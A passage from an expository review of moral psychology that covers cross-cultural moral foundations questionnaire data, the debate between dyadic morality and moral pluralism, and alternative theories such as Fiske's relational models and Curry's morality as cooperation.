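Interviews also take a long time, so these two studies covered only a few places. Later researchers used questionnaires to reach many more countries, but questionnaires mainly show which values people endorse, not which they invoke.

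### Six scores in nineteen nations

Graham and his co-workers used the MFQ-1 to make an early comparison between cultures in 2011. Participants from South, East and Southeast Asia scored higher than Westerners on loyalty and purity, and only very slightly higher on care, fairness and authority. But all of them had found an American academic website and answered in English, so they were not very typical of people in Asia.

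Atari and colleagues had better samples for the MFQ-2, with about 205 people in each of 19 nations, matched to the population by age, gender and political views. They related people's scores to their nation's cultural distance from the United States, an index that runs from 0 (identical populations) to 1. Of the nations studied, New Zealand is the closest (.053) and Egypt the furthest (.234).

Greater cultural distance was associated with higher scores on all six foundations. The correlation was strongest for purity, at .43, followed by loyalty at .25. For care, equality, proportionality and authority it was between .15 and .18, and the result for equality could be due to chance. The distance index was available for only 14 of the 19 nations. It is also based on answers to the World Values Survey, which includes questions about religion and sexual behavior, so a purity scale that focuses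 heavily on chastity was bound to correlate with it to some extent.

Purity scores were more closely tied to religion than to distance. Muslims averaged 3.94 on purity, Christians 3.21 and people with no religion 2.45. These three categories accounted for about 46 percent of the variation in purity scores (omega squared = .46), compared with about 24 percent for loyalty, 22 percent for authority, and less than 10 percent each for care, equality and proportionality.

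Religion and nationality are hard to separate in these data because about 84 percent of the Muslims lived in Egypt, Morocco, Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates. Atari and colleagues conclude that religious differences exceed national ones, citing a spread of 2.16 between religions against 0.36 between nations. But those figures appear to come from a model of self-reported religiosity, not moral values, and people without a religion would be expected to score lower on religiosity.

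The published averages, which allow a fairer comparison, imply that nationality accounts for about 30 percent of the variation in how much people value purity, compared with 46 percent for religion, even though there are 19 nations and only three religious categories. So religion probably does matter more than nationality for purity. Nationality accounts for about 14 percent of the variation in care, so most of the disagreement about care is between people in the same country.

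The figure for care may be small partly because the scale stops at 5. The average was above 3.6 everywhere except Japan, and people who already answered 5 could not report caring more.

### Do the foundations form the same groups everywhere?

Nations can also differ in which values correlate. In the United States, a person who scores high on loyalty usually scores high on authority and purity too, but a high loyalty score is a weak predictor of the person's care score. The division into individualizing and binding foundations is based on this pattern.

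Atari and colleagues looked for the split between individualizing and binding foundations in each of the 19 nations and mostly did not find it. In 16 of them, all six foundations formed a single group. In Ireland and New Zealand, care and equality formed one group and the other four foundations another, much as in the United States. In Peru, equality went with purity. The researchers conclude that the split depends on culture.

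The conclusion fits the results from Ghana, where the two groups of foundations were practically the same. However, samples of about 205 people are small for this kind of analysis and may fail to show a weak division. Response bias could also have made the foundations look more alike, as it may have in Ghana. A cautious researcher should at least check that the two groups exist in a country before reporting an "individualizing" score for it.

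### Can researchers compare the averages?

National averages mean little unless the questionnaire works the same way in different groups, a condition called measurement invariance. Atari and colleagues cite two tests of the 20-item short form of the MFQ-1 that seem to contradict each other.

Iurino and Saucier (2020) could not establish the five foundations across students in 27 countries. In each of the first nine countries they tried, the five-factor model gave at least one correlation between foundations above 1, which is impossible and usually means that the model has more factors than the data support. By contrast, *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory* (Doğruyol, Alper and Yilmaz, 2019) found the five factors in data from 30 societies.

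The two teams disagree less than it seems. Doğruyol and colleagues divided their societies into two blocs, which can hide problems in individual countries, and Atari and colleagues object to such a crude division. But even with only two blocs, Doğruyol and colleagues found that the strength of the link between items and their foundations differed between the blocs. The short form therefore passed the first step of the invariance test in their study but had trouble at the second, while in the other study it failed at the first. Either result means that researchers should not use it to rank countries. The full MFQ-1 did no better in a comparison of Iran and the United States, where it failed all three steps.

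For the MFQ-2, Atari and colleagues used a less strict method called alignment, which allows for some items working differently in some countries. Suppose Argentines and Moroccans care equally about purity, but Argentines are more reluctant to describe the body as a temple. That item would have an unusual starting point, or intercept, in Argentina. With six items and 19 nations, each foundation has 114 intercepts, and a common rule of thumb is that no more than 25 percent of them should be unusual.

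| Foundation | Intercepts out of line |
|---|---|
| Care | 5.3% |
| Proportionality | 11.4% |
| Authority | 16.7% |
| Equality | 21.9% |
| Loyalty | 24.6% |
| Purity | 39.5% |

Every foundation except purity met the threshold. Loyalty met it narrowly, with 28 of 114 intercepts (24.6 percent), and one more would have put it over. Atari and colleagues recommend caution when comparing national averages for purity, and they traced much of the problem to Argentina, Chile and the item about the temple.

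Loyalty and purity are also the foundations most strongly related to cultural distance, so the largest reported differences between cultures are the ones researchers can compare least safely. The gap in purity between Egypt and Ireland, 1.68 points on a scale from 1 to 5, is probably too big for a few odd items to explain, but a gap of a few tenths of a point could easily be an artifact.

### Subtracting each nation's average

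Alignment cannot detect every kind of response bias. If people in one country answer every item half a point lower than people elsewhere, no item stands out from the others, so the method will make people in that country appear to care less about everything.

Japan may be such a case. It had the lowest average in the study on five of the six foundations, including care, and was among the lowest on purity. Japanese respondents might care less about suffering than people in the other 18 nations, or they might be more reluctant to say that a statement describes them "extremely well". The MFQ-2 has no reverse-keyed items to help tell these explanations apart.

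One common remedy is centering, which means subtracting a nation's average across the six foundations from each of its six scores. The average is 4.18 for Egypt, 2.73 for Japan and 3.33 for Ireland. The table shows the original scores, with the centered scores in parentheses.

| Foundation | Egypt | Japan | Ireland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 4.38 (+0.20) | 3.03 (+0.30) | 4.01 (+0.68) |
| Equality | 3.56 (-0.62) | 2.27 (-0.46) | 2.94 (-0.39) |
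| Proportionality | 4.37 (+0.19) | 3.14 (+0.41) | 3.73 (+0.40) |
| Loyalty | 4.42 (+0.24) | 2.66 (-0.07) | 3.29 (-0.04) |
| Authority | 4.18 (0.00) | 2.67 (-0.06) | 3.49 (+0.16) |
| Purity | 4.19 (+0.01) | 2.63 (-0.10) | 2.51 (-0.82) |

On the original purity scores, Japan is close to Ireland and far from Egypt. After centering, Japan is 0.11 points from Egypt and 0.71 points from Ireland, because Japanese and Egyptian respondents gave purity about the same weight as their other values, while Irish respondents gave it much less.

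Both the raw and the centered scores can mislead. Centering corrects for a habit of giving high or low answers, but it also removes any real difference in how much people care about morality overall. If Egyptians really feel more strongly than the Japanese about all six concerns, the centered scores won't show it.

Centered scores also depend on one another, because they always add up to zero. If the Irish came to care more about equality and their other views stayed the same, their centered purity score would fall. Using a different list of foundations would change the scores too, because each nation's average would be based on different foundations.

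The broad contrast in purity remains after centering. The four Muslim-majority nations have centered purity scores between -0.08 and +0.01, while Argentina, Chile, Ireland and New Zealand fall between -0.64 and -0.82. We can be fairly confident that purity ranks higher among the values of Egyptians and Saudis than among those of the Irish. We cannot tell from these data whether the Japanese care little about purity.

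### An Iranian value that was not on the list

Comparisons of this kind, like Kohlberg's interviews abroad, only cover the values that the researchers thought to include.

In *Foundations of morality in Iran*, Atari, Graham and Dehghani (2020) report six studies with 1,945 participants. They tested a Persian translation of the MFQ-1, compared Iranians with Americans, and looked beyond the theory's list by interviewing people about their moral values. The interviews pointed to qeirat, an Iranian concept of honor centered on protecting one's female relatives, romantic partner, wider family and country. A man with a strong sense of qeirat might feel bound to confront a stranger who makes a crude remark to his sister, and ashamed if he didn't.

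The researchers propose qeirat as an additional foundation in Iran, beyond the original five. It could instead be one of the virtues that, according to the theory, cultures build from a few shared foundations. The brother may be acting from a combination of care for his sister, loyalty to his family and ideas about sexual purity. Under either interpretation, the questionnaire has a gap, because it lets an Iranian report that he would defend his country but has no item about defending his family's honor.

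The theorists' requirement that a foundation be widespread is also hard to apply to honor. Qeirat is specifically Iranian, but many other societies have ideas of family honor. Atari and colleagues list honor as a candidate foundation and say that nobody yet has a measure of it that works across cultures. Without one, researchers can't tell whether Iran is unusual in this respect or whether psychologists just happened to study honor there.

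### Dividing a thousand dollars

Researchers can also avoid abstract questionnaire statements by asking people what they would do in a specific situation. Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden (2025), in *Universalism*, did this with 63,788 people in 60 countries that contain 85 percent of the world's population. Gallup interviewers asked each respondent to imagine that they had earned $1,000, or a comparable sum in local currency, and had to give it all away to two people with the same standard of living.

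In some questions, respondents decided how much to give a stranger from their own country and how much to give someone closer, such as a relative, friend, neighbor or person of the same religion. In another, they decided between a compatriot and someone from anywhere in the world. The economists call a person universalist if they give both people the same amount. The answers relate to loyalty and care because they show whether people think they owe more to those close to them.

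On average, respondents in China, India and Israel gave about 26 percent to the more distant person, and Ethiopians gave 46 percent. People in richer countries were, if anything, slightly less universalist, which contradicts a popular idea in cultural psychology that rich Western societies are unusually fair to strangers. The economists had predicted that educated people in cities would be more universalist. This held in Western Europe, the United States and Australia, but elsewhere educated people in cities were less universalist than other people.

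An earlier version of the paper, *Moral Universalism* (Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden, 2022), also examined whether people thought that favoring their own side was right. Half of the respondents were told to do what they thought was morally right. They gave the closer person only 0.6 percentage points less than the other respondents, who gave 63.4 percent. So most people who favor a relative or a friend do not seem to see it as a weakness. Whom people favored was also similar across countries, and in 55 of the 60 countries they favored family most.

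The survey results for some countries don't match their MFQ-2 scores. Nigerians and Moroccans had two of the four highest loyalty scores among the 19 nations, yet they were among the most universalist in the survey. The Japanese had the lowest loyalty score but were less universalist than most. One explanation is that the MFQ-2 measures loyalty largely as loyalty to one's country, and a patriot may be happy to share with a stranger from the same country. Another is response bias, because a habit of giving high answers raises a loyalty score but has no obvious effect on how someone splits $1,000.

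The money question also has weaknesses. In 11 percent of the decisions, people gave less to the closer person, and many of these answers seem mistaken. People who gave most of the money to strangers were less likely to say they had recently helped one. The economists therefore reversed the answers of 6.8 percent of respondents, but most of their results were nearly the same without this correction.

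Boyer Kassem and Duchene, in *How to properly measure moral universalism*, criticize an earlier American version of the question about compatriots and foreigners. Respondents who want both people to benefit equally might give an American more because they expect the money to do less for someone in the United States. The instruction to imagine two people with the same income may also lead respondents to ignore very poor countries. These objections are reasonable, but they do not affect the choice between a friend and a stranger in the same country.

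### How much do people within a country differ?

In the 60-country survey, country of residence accounted for only 8.4 percent of the variation in universalism, so knowing where someone lived would not help much in guessing what they would do. The average Ethiopian and the average Chinese respondent were 20 percentage points apart, but both countries had people who split the money equally and people who gave nearly all of it to the closer person.

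Mohammad Atari and Jonathan Haidt say that treating a country as a culture is an oversimplification in their UK World Values Survey essay, *Moral foundations theory and its implications for the World Values Survey community*. Besides religion, class and politics, researchers have looked most closely at differences by sex and age.

In 2020 Atari and two colleagues compared men and women in 67 countries using answers to the MFQ-1. *Age, gender, and score distributions of moral foundations* (Zakharin and Bates, 2026) summarizes the results. Women scored higher on care (a standardized difference of .45), purity (.20) and fairness (.17). Men and women hardly differed on loyalty or authority. The sample included 348,660 people, but three quarters of them were American and all had visited YourMorals.org. In a second international sample of 11,969 people, the difference in care was only .27.

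On the MFQ-2, the difference in care almost disappeared, with women in the 19 nations scoring 0.03 points higher than men on the five-point scale. Atari and colleagues suggest that the older items also measured compassion and nurturing, on which women may rate themselves higher. But when Zakharin and Bates analyzed MFQ-2 answers from 1,659 people in Britain and about 830 in the United States, women again scored clearly higher on care in both countries. The new items alone therefore cannot explain why the difference nearly disappeared in the 19 nations.

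The two international studies also gave conflicting results on where men and women differ most. The 67-country study found larger differences in individualistic societies with more gender equality, while the 19-nation study found slightly smaller ones in WEIRD populations. The studies used different questionnaires and very different samples, so it would be premature to build a theory on either result.

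Age made a larger difference in Zakharin and Bates's samples. Older people scored higher on loyalty, authority and purity, lower on equality, and about the same on care. On a combined score for proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity, an 80-year-old would be expected to score 0.78 standard deviations higher than an 18-year-old. For comparison, Egypt and Ireland are about 2.1 standard deviations apart on purity. The age gap might mean that people become more traditional with age or that each generation is less traditional than the last, and a survey from a single period cannot show which.

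### Who answers an online survey?

All 19 of the MFQ-2 samples came from commercial online panels. Atari and colleagues acknowledge that their participants had enough education to complete a survey on the internet, and that none lived in small traditional communities where people produce their own food and deal mostly with relatives and neighbors. (Anthropologists' written records do cover such communities, and researchers have used them to study moral rules about cooperation in 60 societies.)

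Language narrowed the samples further. Kenyans and Nigerians answered in English and the Swiss in French, which most Swiss do not speak at home. The researchers list Spanish as the language for Morocco, where few people speak it. Unless that is a misprint, the Moroccan sample was very unusual.

Better samples are possible. Gallup reached most respondents in the 60-country survey by calling random telephone numbers, and in India and Pakistan it interviewed people in person. The British team of the World Values Survey has added the MFQ-2 to its questions, which should give more reliable figures for at least one country.

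In the 1993 study, poorer people in Brazil were much more likely than university students to condemn a harmless offense. They are also among the people online panels are least likely to reach. If educated people resemble one another across countries, as they did in Philadelphia, Recife and Porto Alegre, online surveys probably make nations look more alike than they are.

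## Are there several foundations, or is all moral judgment about harm?

Egyptians score much higher on purity than the Irish, but a purity score does not show why someone condemns an act. A father in Cairo who condemns sex before marriage may find it degrading in itself, or he may believe that it would ruin his daughter's life. If most people with high purity scores are worried about that kind of harm, the questionnaires measure differences in beliefs about what is harmful, and descriptive monism may be true.

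Schein and Gray (2017) develop this idea in *The Theory of Dyadic Morality*, arguing that people judge an act wrong to the degree that it looks like one mind hurting another.

### An agent, a victim and damage

"Dyadic" means "involving a pair". Schein and Gray define harm as requiring an agent who acts intentionally, a victim who can suffer, and damage that the agent does to the victim. Acts fit this template to different degrees, just as a robin seems a better example of a bird than an ostrich does. A chief executive who slaps a two-year-old fits it closely, so people condemn him strongly. A toddler who squashes an ant hardly fits it, because people think that toddlers plan little and ants feel little.

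According to the theory, a wrong act also breaks a norm and arouses negative feelings. Someone who spits in his own soup at a restaurant before eating it breaks a norm and disgusts the other guests, but he hurts nobody. Schein and Gray therefore expect the guests to find him revolting but not immoral.

Gray and two colleagues tested the template with made-up verbs. Participants read sentences such as "John gished Mary" and quickly judged John. They condemned him more if he gished her intentionally than accidentally, and more if Mary cried than if she laughed. Since nobody knows what gishing is, the hints of harm must have produced the condemnation. This is good evidence that harm is enough to make people condemn an act, which pluralists accept, but it does not show that people need to see harm before they condemn anything.

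### Harm according to whom?

Perceived harm is the damage that the person judging an act believes it does. It can differ from the harm an outside observer would count, such as broken bones and tears. Schein and Gray's theory is only about perceived harm. They mention two turkey farmers who both know that one of them keeps his birds in tiny cages. That farmer perceives no victim and sees nothing wrong with it. The other believes that turkeys have a rich mental life, so he perceives the birds as victims and is appalled.

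The same distinction lets Schein and Gray account for loyalty and purity. A conservative may see a burning flag as damage to the nation, and a believer may see blasphemy as damage to a soul. Turiel and his colleagues had made a similar argument about the Hindu son who ate chicken. Schein and Gray point out that if there were 5 kinds of agent, 20 kinds of damaging act and 15 kinds of victim, people could make 1,500 kinds of moral judgment.

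Schein and Gray say they embrace pluralism because their theory allows for so much variety. But they think only perceived harm turns a broken norm into a moral wrong, so in the descriptive sense they are monists.

### Victims in acts written to be harmless

Many participants saw harm in the offenses that Haidt and his co-workers had designed to be harmless. Schein and Gray report that in the 1993 study in Philadelphia and Brazil, 59 percent of adults named a victim in the case of consensual incest.

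If people invent such victims after judging an act wrong, as Haidt's intuitionism suggests, those with more time to think should find more of them. In 2014 Gray, Schein and a colleague asked people to rate plainly harmful acts, plainly harmless ones such as taking the bus, and supposedly harmless offenses such as rubbing feces on a Bible. Half of the participants had to answer quickly, and they perceived more harm than those who had plenty of time. In a related experiment, people who had just read about such offenses thought that children in photographs were suffering more, but not that they were more bored.

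These results count against the idea that talk of harm is only an excuse, but they do not show that people perceive harm before they condemn the act. Schein and Gray themselves describe a process called dyadic completion, in which people who think an act is wrong automatically start to see a victim. This could easily happen within a second.

The same problem affects the correlations that Schein and Gray cite. Gray and Keeney (2015) asked people about purity violations such as selling one's soul or rolling around in urine. Ratings of the acts' harmfulness correlated .70 with how strongly people condemned them, which is a high correlation but leaves about half of the variation in condemnation unexplained. Ratings of harm and impurity correlated above .86, which Gray takes to mean that people hardly distinguish the two. But someone who thinks an act is terrible may rate it high on every negative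 scale, and dyadic completion would raise the correlation even if people judged the act impure before they saw harm in it.

Gray and Schein have also looked for perceived harm among people who deny that they care about consequences. Some opponents of genetically modified food say they would oppose it whatever its benefits. *No Absolutism Here* (2016) reports that perceived harm predicted their opposition better than disgust did, though the size of the gap depends on the statistical model. The result is a reason to be cautious about people's descriptions of their own morality. However, food is an easy case for the theory, since people have obvious reasons to worry about what they eat.

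### Condemning an act without a reason

The best-known evidence for the pluralist side is moral dumbfounding, which occurs when someone maintains a moral judgment but cannot give a reason for it. Haidt and two colleagues first studied it with 30 participants and never published the results in a journal.

*The causal cognition of wrong doing* describes a study in which students at the University of Virginia heard the Heinz dilemma, a story about incest between a brother and sister, and a story about cannibalism. The researchers also invited them to drink juice that had touched a sterilized cockroach and to sign away their souls. In the incest story, the siblings used contraception and nobody was hurt. Whenever a student mentioned a harm, such as deformed children, the experimenter explained why it didn't apply. Students eventually ran out of reasons but still thought the siblings had done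 wrong. Pluralists argued that if the students could no longer point to any harm, something else must have produced their judgment.

Schein and Gray reply that people who are afraid of flying would also be speechless if they were asked to explain their fear but forbidden to mention danger, even though danger is what frightens them.

Edward Royzman and two colleagues had supported this reply in 2015 by asking participants whether they believed the incest story. Many did not accept that the siblings' relationship would have no bad consequences. The researchers also offered participants possible reasons for their judgment, based on harm or on norms. When they excluded everyone who endorsed one of those reasons, dumbfounding almost disappeared.

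However, endorsing a reason from a list is easier than having one. McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report in *Just wrong?* that Royzman's rule had a false exclusion rate of 50 percent. Using a better rule, with a rate below 10 percent, McHugh and others still found dumbfounded people whose answers they could not trace to harm or norms.

McHugh and colleagues also measure dumbfounding cautiously. After three counterarguments, participants choose between saying that nothing is wrong with the act, that it is wrong and they can give a valid reason, and that it is wrong but they can't think of a reason. Only people who admit to having no reason count as dumbfounded. Those who insist that "it's just wrong" do not count, because critics might say they are stating a norm.

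Dumbfounding therefore probably does occur, though less often than Haidt's early work suggested. But it need not involve a purity foundation. *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)* proposes that it results from ordinary learning. People mostly hear taboo acts called wrong with little discussion, so they never learn the reasons. For example, McHugh and colleagues mention a committee of the Scottish parliament that took less than a minute to reject a petition to legalize incest between adults. A person could learn to condemn incest this way without any innate sense of purity, and without thinking of a victim. Dumbfounding is thus better evidence that people judge by intuition than that they have several foundations.

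### Odd acts, mild acts and the meaning of purity

Pluralists also argue that people judge purity violations by different rules than harm violations. In Young and Saxe's study, for instance, intent mattered less when people judged incest than when they judged violence. Schein and Gray object that the acts also differed in severity. They argue that people condemn murder more than incest, so their condemnation can drop further when the act is an accident.

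Gray and Keeney found that the purity scenarios researchers had been using were generally both odder and milder than the harm scenarios. A typical harm scenario involves someone sticking a pin into a child's hand, while a purity scenario might involve actors crawling around naked and urinating on stage. If people react differently to the actors, it could be because the performance is bizarre. When Gray and Keeney instead used impure acts that participants had come up with, such as prostitution and adultery, the apparent differences disappeared. This is a serious objection to older experiments that did not match the acts for oddness and severity. It does not show that purity and harm are the same, because the participants' examples are also much easier to see as harmful than a strange performance is.

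Some evidence for a difference is harder to explain this way. Rottman and Young (2019) found that people's judgments of harmful acts depended strongly on how often and on what scale someone committed them, while judgments of sacrilege and deviant sex depended on this much less. Beating a dog ten times is clearly worse than beating it once, but a believer may think that spitting on an altar ten times is hardly worse than doing it once. If perceived harm drove both kinds of judgment in the same way, increasing the frequency or scale of the act should make both about equally harsher. The mildness of an offense alone doesn't obviously explain the result, since a mild offense has more room to get worse.

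The two camps also disagree about why people condemn suicide. In *Purity matters more than harm in moral judgments of suicide*, Rottman, Kelemen and Young (2014) defended a role for purity against Gray's criticism. The case is interesting because suicide does such obvious harm that a harm-based theory should easily explain why people condemn it.

Gray later questioned whether psychologists know what purity is. *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology* (Gray, DiMaggio and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 158 papers that defined purity and found about nine meanings, including respect for God, chastity, self-control and avoiding germs. Researchers have counted incest, selling one's soul, keeping an untidy room and deliberately wearing unmatched clothes as violations of purity. About 96 percent of the definitions combined at least two meanings, as did 96 percent of the 135 measures of purity.

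The reviewers also concluded that psychologists define purity mainly by what it is not. About 76 percent of the definitions contrasted it with harm. The reviewers compared this to defining a kind of animal as "not a cat", which would include woodpeckers and sponges. With a definition this broad, if an experiment on incest did not support the theory, a defender could switch to a different kind of impurity.

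The figure of 76 percent overstates the problem. Only 16 percent of the definitions included an explicit claim that impure acts need not harm anyone. The other 60 percent mostly described purity alongside a separate description of harm, as almost any paper that introduces the five foundations would. By that standard, many definitions of loyalty would also count as defining it as "not harm". Two studies that Gray and colleagues cite on how similar violations seem provide a better comparison. In the first, Americans rated the usual purity scenarios as less alike than the usual harm or loyalty scenarios.

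Purity therefore looks like the least unified item on the theorists' list. It already had the weakest support under their own criteria for a foundation. Schein and Gray add that it often explains nothing. If "purity" just means a tendency to moralize deviant sex, saying that Pat condemns bestiality because of purity means only that Pat condemns it because Pat condemns such things. But even if purity were split into chastity, reverence and fear of germs, it would not follow that all of these are about harm, and the list of foundations might instead get longer.

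### Can harm explain too much?

Schein and Gray suggested in SPSP's *Making Sense of Moral Disagreement* that their studies had "disconfirmed moral foundations theory on its own terms". Haidt, Graham and the psychologist Peter Ditto replied in another article for SPSP and compared dyadic morality to a Volkswagen diesel, whose engine behaved differently during emissions tests.

Haidt and his colleagues mainly objected that Schein and Gray claim all moral judgment comes down to harm, but test only the weaker claim that harm is the most common or important concern. Haidt and his colleagues accept the weaker claim, at least for Western societies, and they also accept dyadic completion. But evidence that harm is important cannot show that the other concerns are unreal.

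They also objected to the methods. One set of seven experiments found few significant differences between liberals and conservatives, and Schein and Gray took this as support for a shared moral mind. But the samples had only 79 to 111 people, and the "conservative" group included moderates. With 50 people in each of two groups, a study has at least an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if that difference is about 0.57 standard deviations or larger. Including moderates would also shrink any difference between the groups, so the experiments are weak evidence that liberals and conservatives share a moral mind.

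A more basic objection is that the concept of harm is too broad. If disrespect counts as harm to authority and impurity as harm to the soul, it is hard to think of a wrong that would not count as harm. Gray and colleagues write that interpersonal harm makes up at least 95 percent of everyday moral concerns. Yet care accounted for only about half of the events in Hofmann and colleagues' phone survey. Schein and Gray cite the same survey as evidence that everyday wrongs are mostly harmful, but they count unfair treatment and betrayed confidences as harms. A pluralist would classify these under fairness and loyalty, so both sides can cite the same data as support.

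Schein and Gray make a similar criticism in return. Haidt once called the foundations "little switches in the brain", but he and his co-workers also deny that they are spots in the brain. When Haidt, Graham and Ditto retreat to the modest claim that the mind is partly prepared, Schein and Gray answer that almost any pattern of adult judgments would fit it. Both criticisms are fair, because each theory is hard to refute in its weak form, though its strong form is easy to test.

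Haidt, Graham and Ditto also pointed out that dyadic morality replaces the question of why people's moral judgments differ with the question of why they see harm in different things. In one of Schein and Gray's experiments, conservatives thought that violations of loyalty, such as burning the flag in private, were both worse and more harmful than unfair acts, which leaves open why conservatives see more harm in such violations than liberals do.

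Jake Womick, Emily Kubin and Gray have since proposed that political disagreement stems from different assumptions about who is vulnerable, in an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Who is a victim?* (2026). They group possible victims into four clusters: the Environment, the Othered, the Powerful and the Divine. Liberals tend to divide the world into vulnerable groups and groups that are hard to hurt, while conservatives see vulnerability as more individual and more evenly spread. When the researchers changed these assumptions experimentally, moral judgments changed too.

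Womick and colleagues conclude that moral disagreement reflects different understandings of harm, "not different foundations". The experimental evidence supports the claim about harm better than the claim against different foundations. Changing how vulnerable someone seems should change people's judgments under either theory, because pluralists also expect people to care about harm. Graham, Atari and colleagues had argued in *Puritanism needs purity, and moral psychology needs pluralism* (2023) that an earlier attempt to reduce moral judgment to harm or fairness could not account for evidence on how people moralize self-control.

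### What would separate the two views?

Schein and Gray say that their theory would be false if perceived harm had no causal link to moral judgment once researchers controlled for norms and feelings. This test is too easy, because Haidt would also expect the theory to pass it. To separate the theories, researchers would need to test whether anything besides harm can make an act seem immoral.

To test the strong claim that all morality is about harm, researchers could look for people who sincerely believe that a certain act harms nobody, including the person who does it, society and anyone's soul. They could then make the act more degrading or more disloyal, but no odder. If people condemned it more without perceiving more harm, the claim would be false. If condemnation rose only after perceived harm rose, purity and loyalty would not be independent sources of judgment.

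Because of dyadic completion, a researcher who measured perceived harm only once could not tell whether it came before or after the condemnation. Researchers could instead try to remove the perception of harm. For example, they might persuade the father in Cairo that sex before marriage would not hurt his daughter's health, marriage or reputation. If he still condemned it just as strongly, a pluralist would count this as evidence for pluralism. But Schein and Gray expect people who lose one reason to perceive harm to find another, so he might now see harm to his daughter's soul. The researchers would therefore have to measure whatever harm he still perceived and check whether it explained his remaining disapproval.

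A study of Chinese participants by Emma Buchtel and others comes close to such a result. As Schein and Gray describe it, participants rated not giving up a bus seat to an elderly person as more immoral than murdering that person. Nobody could think that keeping the seat did more harm. Schein and Gray suspect that the researchers had measured politeness, and add that norms matter in their own theory too. The suspicion is reasonable, since a word used to translate "immoral" may mean something closer to "uncivilized". But a monist who uses norms to explain why a smaller harm seems more immoral has given up the claim that perceived harm alone determines how wrong an act seems.

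Gray already gives feelings a role in moral judgment. In *The Affective Harm Account (AHA) of Moral Judgment*, Gray, MacCormack and colleagues (2022) try to reconcile harm with disgust by distinguishing perceived harm from both gut arousal and ratings of how disgusting an act is. If these feelings can add to condemnation without adding to perceived harm, the remaining disagreement between Gray and Haidt is much smaller than the titles of the papers suggest.

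Both theories could also be partly right, because they describe different stages. Haidt, Graham and Ditto mainly describe what children are ready to learn, while Schein and Gray describe what happens when an adult judges an act. Children might learn to care about flags and graves more easily than about curtains. As adults, they might condemn flag burning because they see their nation as a victim. The foundations would then explain where people perceive harm, and the template would explain how they turn that perception into a judgment. But if some adults condemn flag burning without perceiving any victim, as some dumbfounded participants seem to do with incest, the template cannot be the whole explanation.

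## What other lists of moral values exist, and do they agree?

Someone can doubt that all morality is about harm without accepting Haidt's list. Haidt and Joseph compiled theirs from earlier works, but other researchers have tried to derive a list from a principle. One such list starts from kinds of relationship, another from problems of cooperation, a third from the difference between restraint and action, and a fourth from conflicts among people's goals. They agree fairly well about duties to one's group, respect for rank and equal sharing, but much less about purity, courage, property and honesty.

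### Four kinds of relationship

The anthropologist Alan Fiske, who did fieldwork among the Moose people of Burkina Faso, thinks people everywhere use four basic models to organize their relationships. Suppose two sisters run a bakery. They eat from the same fridge without keeping track (communal sharing). The elder decides what they bake (authority ranking). They take turns getting up at four in the morning (equality matching), and they divide the profits in proportion to the money each put in (market pricing).

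Fiske's four models correspond to four types of measurement scale. Communal sharing works like a set of labels, because it only matters who belongs to the group. Authority ranking puts people in order but doesn't measure how much higher one stands than another. In equality matching, people keep track of differences, such as the two early mornings one sister owes the other. Market pricing uses ratios, so people can compare unlike things such as flour and hours of work. This correspondence gives Fiske a reason to stop at four, which Haidt and Joseph never had for their list. However, relationships need not follow the scales statisticians use.

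Rai and Fiske (2011), in *Moral Psychology Is Relationship Regulation*, attach a moral motive to each model. Unity is the motive to help members of one's group according to need and to protect the group from threats and contamination. Hierarchy requires subordinates to obey and superiors to protect them. Equality requires an even balance, including returning favors and taking revenge in kind. Proportionality is much like the foundation of that name, but it also covers weighing benefits against drawbacks. Atari and colleagues drew on this work when they split fairness into equality and proportionality, though their equality items leave out revenge.

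Rai and Fiske argue that whether an act is wrong depends on the relationship in which it occurs. If one of two sisters takes the last loaf home, she steals nothing as long as they share everything, but she owes for it if they keep accounts. Rai and Fiske apply the same reasoning to a killing in Syria, where Zahra al-Azzo's brother murdered her after a man had kidnapped and raped her, and the family celebrated. They don't excuse the murder, but they argue that the family acted from unity, because it believed that the rape had defiled it, and that the same motive leads other families to care for a victim. Since the motive can lead to either murder or care, researchers can't use it to predict which will follow unless they already know how a particular family understands its unity.

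Experiments suggest the relationship matters. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues found that proposers who had won the role by doing well on a quiz offered less than those who got it by chance, but the other players did not refuse more often. Rai and Fiske suspect the quiz created a hierarchy. The players may also have thought the winners had earned a larger share, which would be a judgment about proportionality.

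Rai and Fiske treat loyalty and purity as forms of one motive, unity. They call honesty "quasi-moral", a trait that makes someone a good partner in any relationship. They also predict that people feel no obligation where they see no relationship. As an example, they cite a 1954 report that the Hopi let children hurt captured birds and were unconcerned, though they knew the birds suffered.

### Seven solutions to problems of cooperation

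Oliver Scott Curry of the University of Oxford starts from game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each person's result depends on what others do. In many of these situations both sides can gain, rather than one gaining only what the other loses. According to Curry's theory, morality as cooperation, moral rules are evolved or invented solutions to recurring problems of this kind. *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) derives seven values this way.

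Family values come from the evolution of helping relatives. A gene for helping can spread if the benefit to the relative, multiplied by the chance that the relative carries the same gene, exceeds the loss to the helper. For full siblings that chance is one half, so a sibling must gain more than twice what the helper loses. Group loyalty solves coordination problems, as when hunters all gain by meeting at the same place. Reciprocity solves exchange problems, where each side is tempted to accept a favor and never return it.

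The other four values are ways to settle a conflict without a fight. Suppose two herders want a well that is worth 4 to each of them, and losing a fight is worth -10. If they fight with even chances, each can expect half of 4 minus half of 10, or -3. They could instead judge who is stronger and let the weaker one give way, which makes bravery a virtue in the strong and respect a virtue in the weak. They could divide the water (fairness) and get 2 each. Or they could leave the well to whoever came first (property), which is also worth 2 on average if each is equally likely to be first.

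Curry and colleagues leave out care because they think it is too general, since people help relatives, friends and trading partners for different reasons. They leave out purity because they see no clear link between it and cooperation. They also don't regard harm as basic, because people condemn assault but approve of punishment and self-defense. The review *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* objects that their theory neglects the role of disgust in moral reactions.

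### Sixty societies

If the theory is right, people in every society should think well of all seven kinds of behavior. Curry and colleagues tested this on a large archive of anthropologists' reports. They used 60 societies from six world regions. Each society had at least 1,200 pages of material and a trained ethnographer who had stayed for more than a year. They collected 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms.

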